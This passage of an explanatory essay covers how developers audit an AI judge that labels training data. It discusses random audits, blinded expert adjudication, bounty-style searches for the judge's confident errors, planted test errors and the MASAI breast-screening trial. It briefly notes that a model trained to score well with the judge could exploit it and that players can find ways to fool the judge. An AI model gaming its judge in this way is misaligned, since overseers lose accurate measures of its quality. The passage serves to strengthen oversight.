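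People still have to read confident items to get this guarantee, because the 500 labelled pairs include pairs at every level of confidence. Those labels are a random audit carried out in advance. Certifying a disagreement rate of at most 1% in the same way would require people to agree with the judge on 230 kept pairs without exception, which is unlikely if people often disagree with one another.

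It also covers only an average. Suppose 5% of the kept items are about medicine doses, and the judge is wrong on all of them but on 3% of the other kept items. The overall error rate is about 8%, so a 10% limit still holds. Errors that most people share with the judge don't count as disagreements.

The calculation also requires the sample and the later items to come independently from the same source. If errors cluster by conversation, 500 pairs provide less information than 500 independent ones would. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change in source by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and applying the threshold to answers from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs at every target level. But nobody had trained those chatbots to score well with this judge, so a developer who trains a model that way still needs fresh labels on kept items.

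### When the auditors are less accurate than the judge

One objection is that ordinary reviewers would do more harm than good on items the judge is confident about. The fact-checking figures support this objection. The human majority was right on about 82% of the 1,638 kept sentences, so it got about 292 wrong, while the AI got 125 wrong.

There were only two possible verdicts, so whenever the AI and the reviewers' majority disagreed, exactly one was right. If they never made a mistake on the same sentence, they would disagree on 417 sentences, and the AI would be wrong on 125 of them, or 30%. Any mistakes they had in common would lower that percentage, so the AI would be wrong in at most about 30% of the disagreements and the reviewers would be wrong in the rest. Replacing the AI's labels with the majority's would raise the number of wrong labels from 125 to 292.

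A developer who used these reviewers only to measure the AI's error rate would also overestimate it. If the AI and the reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 23% of the kept sentences, three times the AI's real error rate of 7.6%.

The developer can try to correct for this. If reviewers are right with probability h, whatever the item, and the AI's error rate is e, the expected disagreement rate is

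d = e × h + (1 − e) × (1 − h), which gives e = (d − 1 + h) / (2h − 1).

With d at 23% and h at 82%, the formula returns the correct 7.6%. But if the developer believes h is 80%, the estimate falls to about 5%, and at 84% it rises to about 10%. A small error in h affects the estimate more than the sampling error in an audit of 1,500 items. The formula also fails if people and the AI find the same sentences hard.

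Audits therefore need better adjudication than ordinary review provides. An expert with access to sources could check all 1,500 items, but a two-stage design would take less expert time. Ordinary reviewers first judge the items without seeing the AI's verdict, since Jain and colleagues found that showing the verdict together with other AI output makes people follow the AI's mistakes. An expert then settles the cases where the reviewers and the AI disagree, about 340 here, without knowing which verdict came from the AI. Li and colleagues used a similar blinded check in their study of the JEV judge.

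The expert also has to read some items on which people and the AI agreed, because both can be wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 of the 1,500 items. If the expert reads a random 100 of the roughly 1,160 agreements, each counts as between 11 and 12 items in the final estimate. The expert then reads about 440 items instead of 1,500. The design still misses errors that the expert also fails to notice.

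There may be no expert to ask on matters of taste. In that case, the best reference is what the actual user preferred, or how opinions divide among people like the users.

Even with perfect adjudication, correcting the audited labels removes few of the errors. Suppose 7,600 of 100,000 kept labels are wrong. An audit of 1,500 finds about 114 of them, and correcting those removes 1.5% of the errors. The audit is mainly useful for measuring the error rate and diagnosing its causes. If 20 of the 114 errors involve wrong medicine doses, the developer can rejudge every dose question in the dataset with a drug reference and fix the judge's instructions. Auditors also see ordinary answers, so they may notice faults that aren't in the rubric.

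Jain and colleagues write that developers already use human judgments to evaluate AI raters. The audit described here also requires that the evaluated items come from the current pipeline and that those the AI judged confidently have a known chance of being selected.

### Searching for confident errors

Most of the items drawn in a random audit are ones the AI judged correctly. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, instead paid people to look for cases that a classifier would get wrong. The reward grew with the size of the classifier's error, so a confident mistake earned the most. People found more errors this way than standard sampling did, and many more confident ones. The cases often formed coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely.

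A developer could offer the same game for an AI judge. Players write a pair of answers and earn a bonus if the judge confidently prefers the worse one. The developer pays the bonuses and pays someone to check that the preferred answer is worse. Players are likely to try things that a random sample would almost never contain, which makes the game useful for finding rare and serious faults.

But it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. Players may find 50 ways to fool the judge that the model in training never uses, and they can overlook a dull error that occurs every day. Once one player finds a trick that earns a reward, others may repeat it, so the developer has to reward new kinds of error more than repeats of known ones.

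*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for searching existing items. The method groups items by similarity and by the model's confidence, then asks a person for the true labels of a few from each group. It then requests more labels from groups where the model was confidently wrong, but still requests some from the others in case the first few labels missed their errors.

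If 40 of 8,500 kept items are wrong dose answers and the grouping puts them together with 60 similar items, a few early draws from that group will probably find one. The method can then concentrate on the rest of the group. Drawing at random from all the kept items would take about 200 draws to find each such error. This advantage disappears if the grouping scatters the errors, for example because it sorts answers by subject when the fault is a style of writing. Because later draws depend on earlier results, the number of errors found is not a reliable estimate of the overall error rate. To estimate that rate, the developer still needs a separate random sample or a record of every item's chance of selection.

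### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray systems can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the system reveals that it was a test. The airport learns how often screeners miss weapons without waiting for real ones.

A developer can plant errors at two points in an escalation pipeline. Planting them in the judge's input tests the confidence threshold for escalation. Suppose the developer takes 200 pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, changes a dose or a date in the better answer so that it becomes the worse one, and runs the altered pairs through the judge. If the judge prefers the altered answer with confidence above the threshold in 60 pairs, the pipeline misses about 30% of errors of this kind, give or take 6 points. People only have to check the planted pairs, to confirm that each altered answer really is worse.

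Planting errors in the audit sample tests the auditors. If they catch 16 of 20, they are probably missing about a fifth of similar real errors, although 20 is too few for a precise figure. Planted errors also make errors more common in the sample, which may help auditors stay alert. But they take up review time, and too many may lead auditors to suspect that every item is a trick.

Planted errors cover only the faults someone has already thought of, and they may be easier to spot than real ones. A person who changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" leaves the rest of the answer intact, while a model that has misunderstood the question may build a persuasive argument around the wrong dose. A high catch rate is therefore weak evidence about real errors, though a low one is a clear warning. The developer also has to remove every planted item before training, or the model will learn from it.

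### Less review instead of none: the MASAI trial

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, tested a system in which low-risk cases still got human review, but less of it. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

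According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. This 45% reduction is consistent with the 44% in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The women's later diagnoses show which cancers the readers missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancer results for 105,915 women. The detection rates in the table's first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

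| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval fell below that limit, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse. The trial does not show that it reduced interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity includes every cancer found at screening,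 even any that would never have caused harm, so interval cancers are the better measure of what screening missed.

The trial supports lighter review more than it supports escalation as developers would practise it. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas an item that never escalates gets no human review. The AI's marks may also have helped the radiologists find cancers, and the trial can't separate that benefit from the effect of the triage.

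A developer could copy the design by having one person look briefly at every kept item. At a minute each, 8,500 items would take about 142 hours, more than the 115 hours needed for the 1,500 escalated items at the fact-checkers' pace. This is practical only if a quick look is enough. A reader can notice in a minute that an answer is rude or ignores the question, but checking a dose takes longer. People who scan thousands of mostly correct items will also overlook some of the rare errors.

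Screening has another advantage over most pipelines, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whereas a wrong label in a training set produces no such signal. Some pipeline errors do surface later. Code that the judge approved may crash, a cited source may turn out not to exist, or a user may come back with a correction. A developer who links these events to the original verdicts gets evidence about items that never escalated, with very little effort. But this evidence is one-sided, since a user who believes a false medical answer has no reason to complain.

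### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

A developer who can't afford extra reviews can escalate fewer items and use the freed reviews for a random audit. Suppose a pipeline processes 10,000 items a week, and its reviewers have time for 1,500. The developer lowers the threshold slightly, so that 1,350 items escalate, and uses the other 150 reviews to check a random sample of the items that did not escalate.

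In the fact-checking results, human review of 280 escalated sentences added about 30 correct labels, or roughly one for every nine reviews. At that rate, giving up 150 such reviews would mean about 16 fewer correct labels a week. The real loss is probably smaller, because the items that no longer escalate are the ones closest to the threshold, where people had less advantage over the AI. An expert would also have to settle about 35 disputes a week, if the auditors are as accurate as the fact-checkers.

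Suppose the judge has been approving wrong doses in 0.5% of kept items. After ten weeks, the developer will have audited 1,500 of these items and found about seven or eight examples, enough to recognise a pattern. Repairing the judge would then prevent more than 40 wrong labels every week, over twice the number of correct labels given up each week to run the audit. If the audit finds only mistakes with no common cause, the developer has given up about 160 correct labels over the ten weeks to get a reliable error rate. It can then audit a smaller sample and return to the full one when the model, the judge or the mix of questions changes.
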